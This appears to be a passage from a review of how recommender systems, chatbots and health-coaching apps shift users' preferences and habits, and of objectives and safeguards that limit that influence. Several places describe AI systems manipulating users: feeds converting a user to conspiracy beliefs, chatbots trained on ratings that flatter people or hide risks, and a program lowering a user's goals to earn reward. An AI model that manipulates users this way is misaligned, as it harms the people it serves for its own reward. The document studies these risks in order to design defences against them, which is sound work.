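Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off, so their chronological feeds would have continued to show the activists' posts. This makes the result harder to interpret, since people may have kept the accounts because they had come to like them or because they never got round to unfollowing them. A stricter test would also reset the list of followed accounts and see whether people chose the same ones again.

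The people in the two tests had also been using different feeds beforehand and may have differed in other ways. A cleaner test of persistence would switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people.

The experiment detected no change in which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identity may change much more slowly than opinions on current issues. If so, a trial lasting a few weeks will detect changes in opinions but miss changes in identity.

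The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a longer experiment, which lasted six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers used a browser extension to rearrange posts on three platforms, and randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankings. The researchers reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. The experiment compared different ways of ranking posts, so it can't show what people would have thought without using social media.

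### Habits people would pay to control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured habits more directly by paying people to use their phones less. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They looked for habit formation, in which using an app more today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and a lack of self-control, in which people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

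To test for habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who had not been offered payment. In the three weeks after that, the difference was 12 minutes a day, about a fifth of the original reduction. A weakened habit would explain this, although some people may have discovered that they didn't miss the apps.

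To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting their own daily limits, most of which could not be overridden immediately. The tool was optional, but 78% set limits that restricted them and kept doing so into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool. This is better evidence that they wanted it than a survey answer, because it would have cost them money.

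People also predicted quite accurately that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended. Yet when the researchers told them about it three weeks in advance, they hardly cut down beforehand. Someone who took their own habits into account would have started early to make the paid period easier. The early reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicted for such a person. This is a problem for any app that relies on informed consent, since people can know that something is habit-forming and still act as if it were not.

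Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes the limits saved, because in the model each day's excess use also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic with volunteers.

The excess also varied widely around the average. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. An operator who looked only at the average could miss the people with the most serious problem. The brief also acknowledges that it is hard to tell an addictive feature from one that people enjoy. The experiment measured the habit as a whole and did not test how much any app's ranking or notifications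 had contributed to it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Hale and Summerfield, 2025) has since looked for a similar pattern with chatbots, in randomised trials with 3,534 people. The trials varied how strongly the chatbot sought a closer relationship with the user by adjusting the model's internal activity. They measured "liking", how pleasant people found the chatbot, separately from "wanting", the desire to keep using it. Over four weeks the two diverged, which can be a sign of growing dependence. People showed signs of continuing to want the chatbot, but using it had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

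If a reader still strongly wants to open the cooking articles but enjoys them less than she did, a habit she regrets is a more likely explanation than a new taste. An operator could ask her two short questions, one about how much she wants to open the articles and one about how much she enjoys them.

### Looking for a walking habit

Health researchers want some habits to form but have trouble detecting them. In *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues (2025) analysed data from ten people in the year-long HeartSteps trial. They fitted a separate model to each person's data to represent how messages, app use, weather, tiredness and busyness might affect one another and the day's walking.

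All ten people viewed more pages of the app on days when they received more messages. For five of them, more page views went with more walking on the same day. The direct link from messages to steps was slightly negative. The messages may have got people to open the app, where something they saw, such as their progress, got them to walk. But people may also have opened the app because they had just been for a walk and wanted to see the result.

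The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. By the researchers' conversion, one extra page view went with 7 to 11 more steps for every minute the person wore the wristband. At the start, the ten people averaged about 6,200 steps a day, or around seven a minute over 15 hours, and it is hard to believe that viewing one more page could double someone's walking.

The model also can't show whether anyone formed a habit, because it assumes that the links stay the same all year, and a growing habit would change them. De La Torre and colleagues recognise this and suggest letting the links vary over time. They also chose only people with less than 40% of their data missing, who were probably more committed than the rest.

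In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed a program to change patients' preferences. It is for ADAPT, a nine-month trial for cardiac rehabilitation patients. The program decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to suggest some activity. Its reward is the patient's score on a weekly questionnaire about how being active makes them feel.

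A weekly reward makes learning difficult because 12 decisions share one score. Suggestions may lead to walks that the person enjoys, which improves the next score, but they may also make the app seem less useful, so the person pays less attention to it and feels worse about activity in later weeks. The program tracks both effects.

In tests on simulated patients based on 28 people from an earlier trial, most versions did no better than sending suggestions at random. The only one that did better divided each weekly score among the 12 decisions, using signs available sooner, such as steps in the four hours after each decision. Its advantage was small unless the simulated benefits of suggestions were larger than the earlier trial indicated. Even a program rewarded for feelings may therefore need step counts to learn quickly, but it will learn the wrong lesson if the person hated a walk that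 added steps.

To find out whether people will keep walking on their own, researchers also have to stop the suggestions and continue measuring. Karapanos and Gouveia (2026) note in *Contrasting Perspectives on Engagement Across Three Digital Behavior Change Interventions* that people quickly return to old habits when they stop monitoring themselves.

A trial that stops the app should also check which habit has formed. In one study, 12 people used watch faces that displayed their recent activity and looked at them an average of 107 times a day. The designers wanted to encourage frequent checking because they hoped it would lead to more walking. But someone could keep checking but lose the habit of walking, and a researcher who measured only app use would count that as success.

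### The people who stop answering

Wristbands record steps automatically, but researchers usually have to ask people about their preferences, and many people stop answering. In PEARL, 99.8% of the 7,711 people analysed completed a survey of their capability, opportunity and motivation at the start. Only 2,059 (26.7%) completed it again at the end, or about 15% of everyone who enrolled.

So few people answered the survey that its results fit a wide range of conclusions. Suppose that 60% of those who answered, or 16% of everyone analysed, had become more motivated. The true share would be 16% if nobody who didn't answer had become more motivated, and 89% if all of them had. The large sample doesn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the missing answers.

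Comparisons between groups can be misleading too. In a separate exit survey by Lee and colleagues, the response rate was 38.7% overall but only 17.9% in the control group. The control participants who answered questions about messages they never received were probably unusually keen, so they may not represent their group.

A missing answer can be informative. In ADAPT, the program treats a missed weekly survey as a sign that the person finds the app a burden. This is better than ignoring the gap, but Liu and colleagues assume that a missed survey gives no further information about how the person feels about exercise. Someone who has come to hate exercise may well skip a questionnaire about enjoying it. The program would then overestimate how much she enjoys exercise, and might keep sending suggestions that make things worse.

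One remedy is to follow up a random sample of the people who did not answer. In PEARL, researchers could have picked 200 of the 5,652 nonrespondents at random and offered to pay them for a two-minute phone call. If most of them replied, researchers would learn more about the whole group from their answers than from another thousand volunteers.

Even when people answer every question, they may give the answers they think researchers want, or interpret a scale differently after months of thinking about their health. Someone who starts at the top of a scale can't show any improvement, so Liu and colleagues left seven people with persistently high scores out of their simulation.

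### When asking changes the answer

Another objection is that survey questions affect the people who answer them. A weekly survey about enjoying exercise may remind people to exercise, make them notice that they like it, or annoy them into deleting the app. In their experiment, Allcott and colleagues used surveys to ask people how much they would ideally use their phones and then help them set matching limits. They think that offering the limits without this step would have had a smaller effect.

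*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) describes an algorithm that treats each question as an action that may harm the person. At each step, it first decides whether to ask. It then updates its estimate of the person's condition, using the answer if there is one, and decides whether to intervene. It learns the longer-term value of both asking and intervening, so it can ask less often when questions do more harm than good.

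Researchers can also measure the effect of asking by randomising how often they ask. They could question half the participants every week and the other half only at the beginning and end. If the two halves walk equally often and give similar final answers, the weekly questions probably made little difference. If the people questioned weekly walk more, the questions are part of the treatment, and an app launched without them may not work as well as it did in the trial.

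## Limiting influence through the objective

A developer who can estimate how a system changes its users can include that estimate in the system's objective. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. Each requires the developer to decide which changes to discourage, because some systems, such as a stop-smoking coach, are meant to change their users.

### Penalising unsafe shifts

One approach is to predict how a new recommender would change people before anyone uses it, and to penalise the changes that look unsafe. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, learn to make these predictions from old records of the items a recommender offered and the item each user chose.

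Such records don't show preferences, so the researchers assume that the better an item suits a person's current preferences, the more likely the person is to choose it. A neural network estimates a user's preferences from their history, and the assumed rule turns this estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices people made. To try out a new recommender, the program simulates a user's choice from the items the recommender offers, adds the items and the choice to the history, and repeats.

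The researchers then define "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful. The simplest safe shift is no change at all. The other is natural drift, which they approximate by what would happen if the recommender picked items at random. At each step, the system maximises

E + ν₁E₀ + ν₂E_drift.

All three terms score the item that the user chose. E scores it by the user's current preferences, E₀ by their initial preferences, and E_drift by the preferences they would have had under natural drift. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ were both 1 in the experiments.

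As an invented example, suppose that a reader values cooking articles at 1 and political articles at 0. Under a random feed, these values would drift to 0.8 and 0.2. A personalised feed could make her value politics at 2 and cooking at 0. If the objective counts only current preferences, a political article shown to the changed reader scores 2 and a cooking article shown to the original reader scores 1, so the feed scores higher by changing her. The new objective also counts her original preferences and those she would have under a random feed. The political article then scores 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the cooking article scores 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8, so changing her no longer scores higher. A large enough change still would, because if the feed could make her value politics at 3, the political article would score 3.2.

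Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, who made ten choices each. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences were more predictable, which meant a recommender could gain by moving users towards those preferences. Average total scores were as follows.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
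| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users to preferences under which they liked its choices. Under their original preferences, users would have got nothing from those choices. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both safe shifts. Engagement fell by about 30%, though the researchers describe the loss as slight. The higher sum is weak evidence of success, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

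These figures come from training and scoring the recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users change, which no developer would have. When the researchers used their learned model for both steps, it still ranked the recommenders correctly. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was nearly right (15.15, against a true sum of 15.52), but its estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36. The model was least accurate about the recommender that changed users most, probably because the old records contained few users in the condition that recommender produced.

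The method also assumes that the rule linking preferences to choices is roughly correct. A somewhat wrong rule did little damage in the simulation, but real people's choices may differ from the rule in other ways.

A forum post, *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, points out that this kind of penalty also discourages good changes, such as coming to love a dish after doubting the recipe. It suggests having a human reviewer judge the predicted preferences instead. The reviewer could then see that a simulated user had become an extremist, and wouldn't need to read the material that caused the change.

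The problem is serious for health apps. A smoker's initial preferences include wanting cigarettes, and natural drift may only deepen the addiction. A penalty for departing from either baseline would penalize a coaching app for helping the smoker quit.

### Removing the credit for changing preferences

Penalties discourage changes in the user, whatever their cause. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead stop the system from gaining by such changes. They divide the state into an ordinary part, S, and a *delicate* part, Z. A part of the state, such as the user's political beliefs, is delicate if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it.

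In the diagram below, A is the system's action and R is its reward.

```
Ordinary objective          Path-specific objective

A ----> S ----> R           A ----> S ----> R
|               ^                           ^
+-----> Z ------+                   Z' -----+
```

On the left, an action can raise the reward by changing Z. On the right, the developer has replaced Z with Z′, the value it would have had if the system had taken some default action. The system chooses the action a that maximises

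expected reward if the system does a, but Z develops as it would after the default action.

Changing the real Z no longer affects this score, so the system has no incentive to do it. The developer can estimate Z′ by simulating a policy they trust, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or holding Z at its present value.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The short way earns a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the path. The long way earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. An ordinary learner pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate, the robot scores its plans as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the robot takes the long way.

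If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short route. This flexibility is useful because it lets a feed adapt when a reader takes up politics independently. But the robot will also take the short route if it knocks the person in by accident. Similarly, a feed that accidentally made someone compulsive could keep serving that compulsion.

The researchers also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service. All three ways of estimating Z′ slowed the drift in interests. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Interests still drifted because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics.

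The method therefore protects people only if their preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because many sources already influence people. Habits seem less stable, and the method would not stop a bandit whose alerts leave people checking their phones compulsively.

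The score is also hard to calculate. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't separate the effect that runs through Z from the rest, so the developer has to trust a simulator's model of how people change.

The developer of a stop-smoking coach, for example, could treat users' fear as delicate but not their confidence. The coach could then plan to build confidence but would gain nothing by planning to frighten people. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

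### Scoring by the user's first preferences

Holding Z at its starting value throughout gives a simpler proposal, which Tom Everitt and colleagues made in 2021. It is to score everything by a frozen model of the user's first preferences. Write r(t; θ) for the score that a person with preferences θ would give to step t, and θ₀ for their initial preferences. The system maximises

r(0; θ₀) + r(1; θ₀) + r(2; θ₀) + …

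In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues found that freezing preferences slowed drift about as well as their other methods. But the simulated readers started with no harmful interests, so the test could not show what happens to people who have them.

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. At the time the chatbot learns his preferences, he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximises the sum above may encourage those patterns for as long as he uses it, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The researchers call this *reward lock-in*.

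The system may even undo a recovery. Suppose that Bob, who in an earlier example could become a conspiracy theorist, is already one when the feed learns his preferences, so every conspiracy video scores 100. If Bob happens to lose his beliefs, he will hate the videos, but the feed will still score them at 100 and act to restore his beliefs. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because the feed could have kept his beliefs in place before each update.

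Freezing the preferences used to score outcomes does not even guarantee that the person's own preferences stay the same. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, which he initially rates highly. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and rates it −10 per step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores outcomes by his initial preferences.

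### Training a second module to limit use

Another way to limit harm is to give part of the system the opposite goal. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, combine two bandits. The rewards are:

- *PutIn*: +1 when the user accepts a recommendation, −1 when they reject it.
- *PutOut*: +1 when the user avoids content, −1 when they stay for a long time.

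In the simplest version, the modules learn separately. In the *paired* version, every interaction updates both.

The simulated users also learn, by two methods at once. One represents habit and the other planning, and they combine as

value of an action = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value.

A user with a low β acts mostly from habit. Users can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or use social media. A short social media session has a 50% chance of becoming a long one, and long sessions can have unpleasant after-effects. For each type of user, the researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps each. They classed behaviour as addicted if the user chose short-term rewards too often, and as balanced if the user alternated between social media and healthy activities.

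The baseline for comparison was a recommender made of two PutIn modules. With it, most users who found the content addictive became addicted, while users who did not gradually left. Separate PutIn and PutOut modules produced more balanced use, but many users eventually stopped using the service. Making PutIn learn more slowly helped. The paired version gave the most stable balance and substantially reduced addiction in every group. It also worked when the number of content types was raised from four to 16.

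Livella and colleagues report these results without percentages, so it is hard to say how much difference pairing made. The baseline, a recommender with two engagement modules, was also easy to beat. Comparing PutOut with a simple limit on session length would show whether it needs to learn at all.

The bigger difficulty is deciding which sessions are excessive. In the simulation, the researchers decide that long sessions lead to harm. A real service can observe only that someone has watched for two hours, and as Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows, a long session can be very good for one user and worthless to another. PutOut would penalize both. It could also learn its own ways to influence people, such as showing dull content that puts them off.

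### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Most of these proposals are choices about which version of a person should score what the system does. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight such choices using the dynamic-reward MDP, their model of a person whose preferences can change. In the table, θₜ stands for the person's preferences at step t, θ_H for their preferences at the end, and Σ for a sum over all steps. Bob starts with his original views, and the horizon is at least three steps.

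| Objective | What the system maximises | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t; θₜ) | Converts him | Pays for moving people to preferences that score higher |
| Final reward | Σ r(t; θ_H) | Converts him | Ignores what the person wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | Σ r(t; θ₀) | Leaves him alone | Can lock in bad preferences |
| Natural-shift reward | Σ r(t; θ), averaged over the θ expected at step t under natural drift | Leaves him alone | Cannot aim for anything better than natural drift |
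| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(t; θₜ), using only policies that leave natural drift unchanged | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | r(t; θₜ) for the present step only | Leaves him alone | Still pays for clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(t; θ*), where θ* is the version judged to be right | Depends on θ* | Someone has to choose θ* |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that every version rates at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | May allow only inaction |

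Feeds that use reinforcement learning mostly resemble the first row. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished replies are closer to the second row. A reply that wins someone over before they rate it gets a good score, which may help explain why these chatbots flatter people. The two 2022 proposals, one by Carroll and colleagues and the other by Farquhar and colleagues, resemble the natural-shift reward. These matches are approximate.

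Five of the objectives do not change Bob, and two convert him. The example of Diana, the tired woman with an AI personal trainer, uses exactly the same numbers, so the five objectives that do not change Bob also fail to get her to exercise, while the two that convert him succeed.

The objectives divide differently for Derek. Under the final, initial, natural-shift and myopic objectives, the system pushes him into poetry. Only the constrained objective, ParetoUD and a well-chosen privileged reward protect both Bob and Derek, and the first two do so by having the system do nothing.

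### Giving every version of the user a veto

ParetoUD needs a closer look because it doesn't forbid influence. It rests on a condition that Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that a person with preferences θ would expect to give to policy π, and let π₀ again be the policy of doing nothing. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ that the person could reach.

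Under a policy that passes, no version of the person would prefer that the system did not exist. Several policies may pass, so a second condition, *Pareto efficiency*, rules out any policy if another passing policy is better for at least one version of the person and worse for none.

Consider a stop-smoking coach, with invented scores. The smoker might want to quit or might not, and either version could become the other.

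| | Score for each coaching session | Score for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit | 5 | 0 |
| Does not want to quit | −2 | 0 |

Over ten sessions, the version of the user who wants to quit scores the coach at 50, and the version who doesn't scores it at −20. Both score silence at 0. The second version would be better off without the coach, so the rule forbids it, no matter how much the first version would benefit.

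This result is reasonable for a smoker who has never wanted to quit, because it stops the coach from overriding her on the grounds that she will be grateful later. But the rule gives the same result for a smoker who wants to quit today and has asked for help, if she might change her mind after a bad week. Carroll and colleagues count a version of her as reachable if any policy open to the system could produce it. So if the coach could send messages that would make her no longer want to quit, the version of her who had received them gets a veto, even if the coach never sends them.

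The rule might still allow some help. Suppose the coach sends one notice a month saying that free help is available. If the willing version scores the notice at 1 and the unwilling version at 0, the rule allows it, and efficiency rules out staying silent. But the rule forbids the notice if the unwilling version finds it even slightly annoying.

A developer could also make coaching available only on request and include the request in the state. The unwilling version might then object only to uninvited sessions and score invited ones at 0, and coaching on request would pass. This is probably the best way to make the rule usable in a health app. It fails if the unwilling version thinks quitting is pointless and so objects to every session, including those she asked for when she felt differently.

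Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings only inaction will pass their test. They suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable for a feed that changes people's politics, but it seems too cautious for a coaching app that smokers have chosen to use.

*Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD for this conservatism and proposes setting a budget for influence instead. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences expected at time t under the system and those expected under some baseline. The system may do whatever improves the person's estimated well-being, provided that

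Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

B is the total budget. As written, the second limit caps how far preferences can move from the baseline, although it is meant to control how fast they change. With δ = 3, it would allow a jump of 2.9 in one day but not a gradual move of 4 over a year.

The total budget has a problem too, because it counts a lasting change again at every step. Suppose a coach raises a smoker's wish to quit by 3 points relative to the baseline, and the change lasts. This uses 3 units of the budget every week, even after the coaching has stopped, and would exceed a budget of 60 after 20 weeks. A change that wore off could stay within the budget, although lasting change is the aim of a stop-smoking programme.

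The proposal also includes a test of *reflective endorsement*, which limits how dissatisfied the person is when they look back. This would help a coach whose clients are glad they quit. But the test relies on the person's preferences at the end, so by itself it has the same weakness as the final reward. A converted Bob would endorse his own conversion. The budget is supposed to prevent such conversions, but one loose enough to permit a good coach may also permit a bad feed.

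*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for addiction, and it treats preferences for smoking as a legitimate target of health programmes because misinformation and addiction helped form them. Deciding to allow influence in such cases depends on knowing how the preference arose, which none of the formulas above take into account. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral preferences vary over time, similarly argues that AI systems should follow some changes in what people want and perhaps ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanisms behind them.

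### Asking people which preferences they want

Ashton and Franklin argue that any safeguard needs to account for people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, and that causal analysis alone is not enough. They therefore criticise Everitt's frozen model and the 2022 proposals by Carroll and by Farquhar, which are meant to separate the system's influence from other changes without accounting for whether the user welcomes that influence.

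Two smokers may enjoy cigarettes equally, but one wishes he didn't, while the other is content to be a smoker. Ashton and Franklin call the first man's smoking a "guilty pleasure". A coaching app that works on his cravings is helping him become who he wants to be, but the same coaching would intrude on the second man. Their choices may look identical, so the app would have to ask each man whether he wants to stop enjoying cigarettes.

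Ashton and Franklin add that people can want a preference they don't yet have. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so that he doesn't miss out on mushroom dishes. A system that kept his tastes fixed would trap him in a state he wants to leave. This is a good argument against treating initial preferences as safe.

People also care about how they change. A smoker might welcome facts about her lungs and support from other people, but refuse to let an app frighten or shame her into quitting, even if that worked better. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Ashton, Franklin and their colleagues call preferences like hers *preference-change preferences*. A developer could use them to decide which paths in a causal diagram to cut. For the smoker, the developer would keep the path through knowledge and cut the path through shame.

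Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change someone and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show people the preferences it has inferred, so that someone who had watched several 1970s musicals could say that this was a passing interest and not a new taste. The first suggestion requires a model that predicts changes in preferences, which Carroll and colleagues tried to build in 2022. Such a model and a request for consent would work better together, since people could then say whether they want the change it predicts.

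This has practical and theoretical problems. *Recognising the importance of preference change* reports that companies have largely dropped systems that use people's stated preferences, such as ratings, because they predict behaviour less well. Users also wouldn't tolerate being asked before every recommendation, so a system would have to ask about broad kinds of change and guess the rest.

Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could change what people want to want. A feed that first convinced Bob that doubting authority is admirable might then get his sincere consent to the conspiracy videos. They reply that such higher-order preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. They also say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could change higher-order preferences. Until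 this is known, it would be safer for developers to rely on what users said before they started using the system, and to ask them again outside the app.

The dynamic-reward model can't directly represent such wishes, because each version of a person scores what the system does, not the change from one version to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score those changes as well. The smoker, for example, would also score the change from not wanting to quit to wanting to. These scores would help distinguish Bob from Diana if she wanted to become more energetic and he didn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. But different versions of a person could score the same change differently, so someone would still have to decide which version's score counts.

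Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective will resolve the problem, but they don't think developers have to wait for one that does. People help friends, pupils and patients through changes of mind without a theory of which self to serve, mostly in ways that others find acceptable. Similarly, countries hold elections even though mathematicians have proved that no voting system can satisfy every reasonable requirement. On this view, a stop-smoking coach needs a compromise that smokers and health professionals can accept, even if nobody can prove it is the best one.

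This seems right for an app with one stated purpose but less reassuring for a general chatbot or feed, whose effects on people are too varied to review one by one. The comparison with friends and teachers also assumes that the helper wants what is good for the person. Carroll and colleagues note that commercial systems will often face economic pressures that conflict with their users' well-being, and a company under that pressure is poorly placed to judge which trade-offs are acceptable.

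## Setting limits on messages and watching the system run

Some limits on influence apply whatever the program's objective is, because they restrict what it can do. These limits don't prevent all unwanted influence, so someone also has to watch the system while it runs.

### Approved messages

Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, strictly limited its learning program, which decided only whether to send a message. Another part of the software then picked the message at random from a fixed library. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, list three equally likely categories: winning a gift, winning a gift for a favourite charity, and either a question and answer (mornings) or feedback on earlier brushing (evenings). Because the learning program did not choose the content, it could not learn that guilt,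 for example, works on a certain kind of person.

PEARL's bandit had more freedom because it chose among the themes in its message bank. Such a program can't invent a threat or a lie, but it can learn who responds to the harshest message the experts approved. Experts should therefore judge each message as if the program will keep sending it to the person it affects most. Approving the messages in advance doesn't prevent changes that come from repetition. Even harmless reminders can leave someone unable to act without one.

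A language model that writes freely can fit each message to the person's circumstances. It might have avoided telling PEARL users to walk on pavements they didn't have. But experts can't read its messages in advance, and it could learn to flatter people or hide risks, as the chatbots trained on simulated ratings did. Its messages are also harder to evaluate, because researchers can estimate the effect of a message that an app sends 2,000 times at random, but not of one that it sends once. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, say that their monitoring guidelines will have to change for language models, partly because the output is unpredictable. As a compromise, a language model could draft messages for experts to approve before they enter the library. This keeps the expert review but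 loses most of the ability to fit a message to the person's circumstances at the time.

### Caps and quiet hours

Oralytics had two decision times a day, so nobody was supposed to get more than two messages a day. The team also set upper and lower thresholds for the number of messages per person, and staff checked the counts daily. The lower threshold matters in a trial because a participant who gets no messages gets little of the treatment.

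A cap on messages holds however large the predicted benefit, unlike the penalty in the Oralytics reward. It limits annoyance and the number of cues that could create a habit of checking the phone. But it doesn't control how the program uses the messages it is allowed to send. For example, a shopping app limited to one alert a day could learn to send it when a person is lonely or bored.

Quiet hours work like the HeartSteps ban on messages to drivers. They can protect sleep, but the program can still exploit users' weak moments at other times. Both rules belong in the software that delivers messages, where a mistake in the learning program can't override them.

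Research can also require a minimum probability of sending a message. Oralytics, like HeartSteps, kept every sending probability above zero. With a minimum of 10%, for example, someone who wanted no messages would still get about 14 over the trial's 140 decision times. The program could never learn to stop messaging that person entirely, so they would need a way to turn messages off.

### Goals that users set

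Most health apps try to increase the same outcome for everyone. Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change*, separate what a message does from how much a person values the result. The program learns the first from all users, and each user supplies the second:

predicted outcome: y = φ · θ + noise

reward = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

Here φ describes the person's situation and the possible action, and θ contains the numbers the program has to learn. Each U scores one goal or preference, such as reaching a step target or getting few notifications. The weights w add up to 1. At each decision, the program draws a plausible θ, predicts the outcome of each action, scores the predictions with that person's formula and takes the action with the best score. It then uses the actual outcome to update its probability distribution for θ.

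Suppose a reminder raises a day's walking from 20 minutes to 30. Ann's goal is 40 minutes and Ben's is 20. Both give a weight of 0.9 to the share of their goal they reach, capped at 1, and a weight of 0.1 to being left alone.

| | Reminder | Silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55 | Send |
| Ben | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1.0 | Stay silent |

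If Ben raises his goal to 40 minutes tomorrow, the program can start sending reminders at once, because it already knows what they do.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that personal goals slow learning by no more than a constant factor, which depends on how sharply the scores respond to the outcome. In simulations, the method did better than training a separate program for each person or giving everyone the same goal. The proof assumes that the program has each person's exact formula and that today's message doesn't affect tomorrow's situation, which rules out fatigue.

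User-defined goals stop an app from pushing people to do more than they want, but it can still use shame to reach those goals unless the user's formula penalises shame. A program that plans ahead could also manipulate the goals themselves. If it persuaded Ann to lower her goal to 20 minutes, it could earn 1.0 by staying silent, instead of 0.675 by helping her walk more. A developer could prevent this by keeping messages about goals out of the program's control.

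### Seeing, pausing and resetting

An app can also let people see what it has inferred about them, pause its messages or reset its personalisation. These controls help when people notice and dislike the app's influence, but do little when people don't notice it or have come to welcome it. For example, once the feed had converted Bob to conspiracy theories, he wouldn't want to reset it.

Such controls can be harder to build than they look. In Oralytics, each phone stored messages for weeks ahead, so a pause button would have to cancel those as well as stop new decisions. This is a practical concern. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) left ten participants out of its analysis because synchronisation problems had caused messages to arrive outside the 70-day study period.

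Oralytics used one model for everyone, so a reset that deleted one woman's data would hardly change the model, and the app would soon rebuild its record of her recent brushing. A more useful reset would move her to fixed rules until she chose to turn personalisation back on, though it still wouldn't undo any habit she had already formed.

### Keeping Oralytics running

The first Oralytics trial enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. The researchers had registered the program as part of the treatment, so they designed it to run without manual changes.

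Every Sunday, the program updated its model using everyone's data. Every morning, it made each person a schedule for all the remaining days. It based that day's decisions on the latest data. For the next two weeks, it reused the person's latest brushing score and assumed they had not opened the app. After that, it chose between sending a message and sending nothing with equal probability. The phone downloaded the new schedule when the person opened the app, and otherwise kept using the old one.

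The program also avoided abrupt changes in its decisions. With ordinary Thompson sampling, even a tiny benefit can push the probability of sending a message close to 1 once the evidence for it is strong. Oralytics set the probability with a smooth curve based on the size of the benefit, so that small differences in the data would lead to only small differences in decisions.

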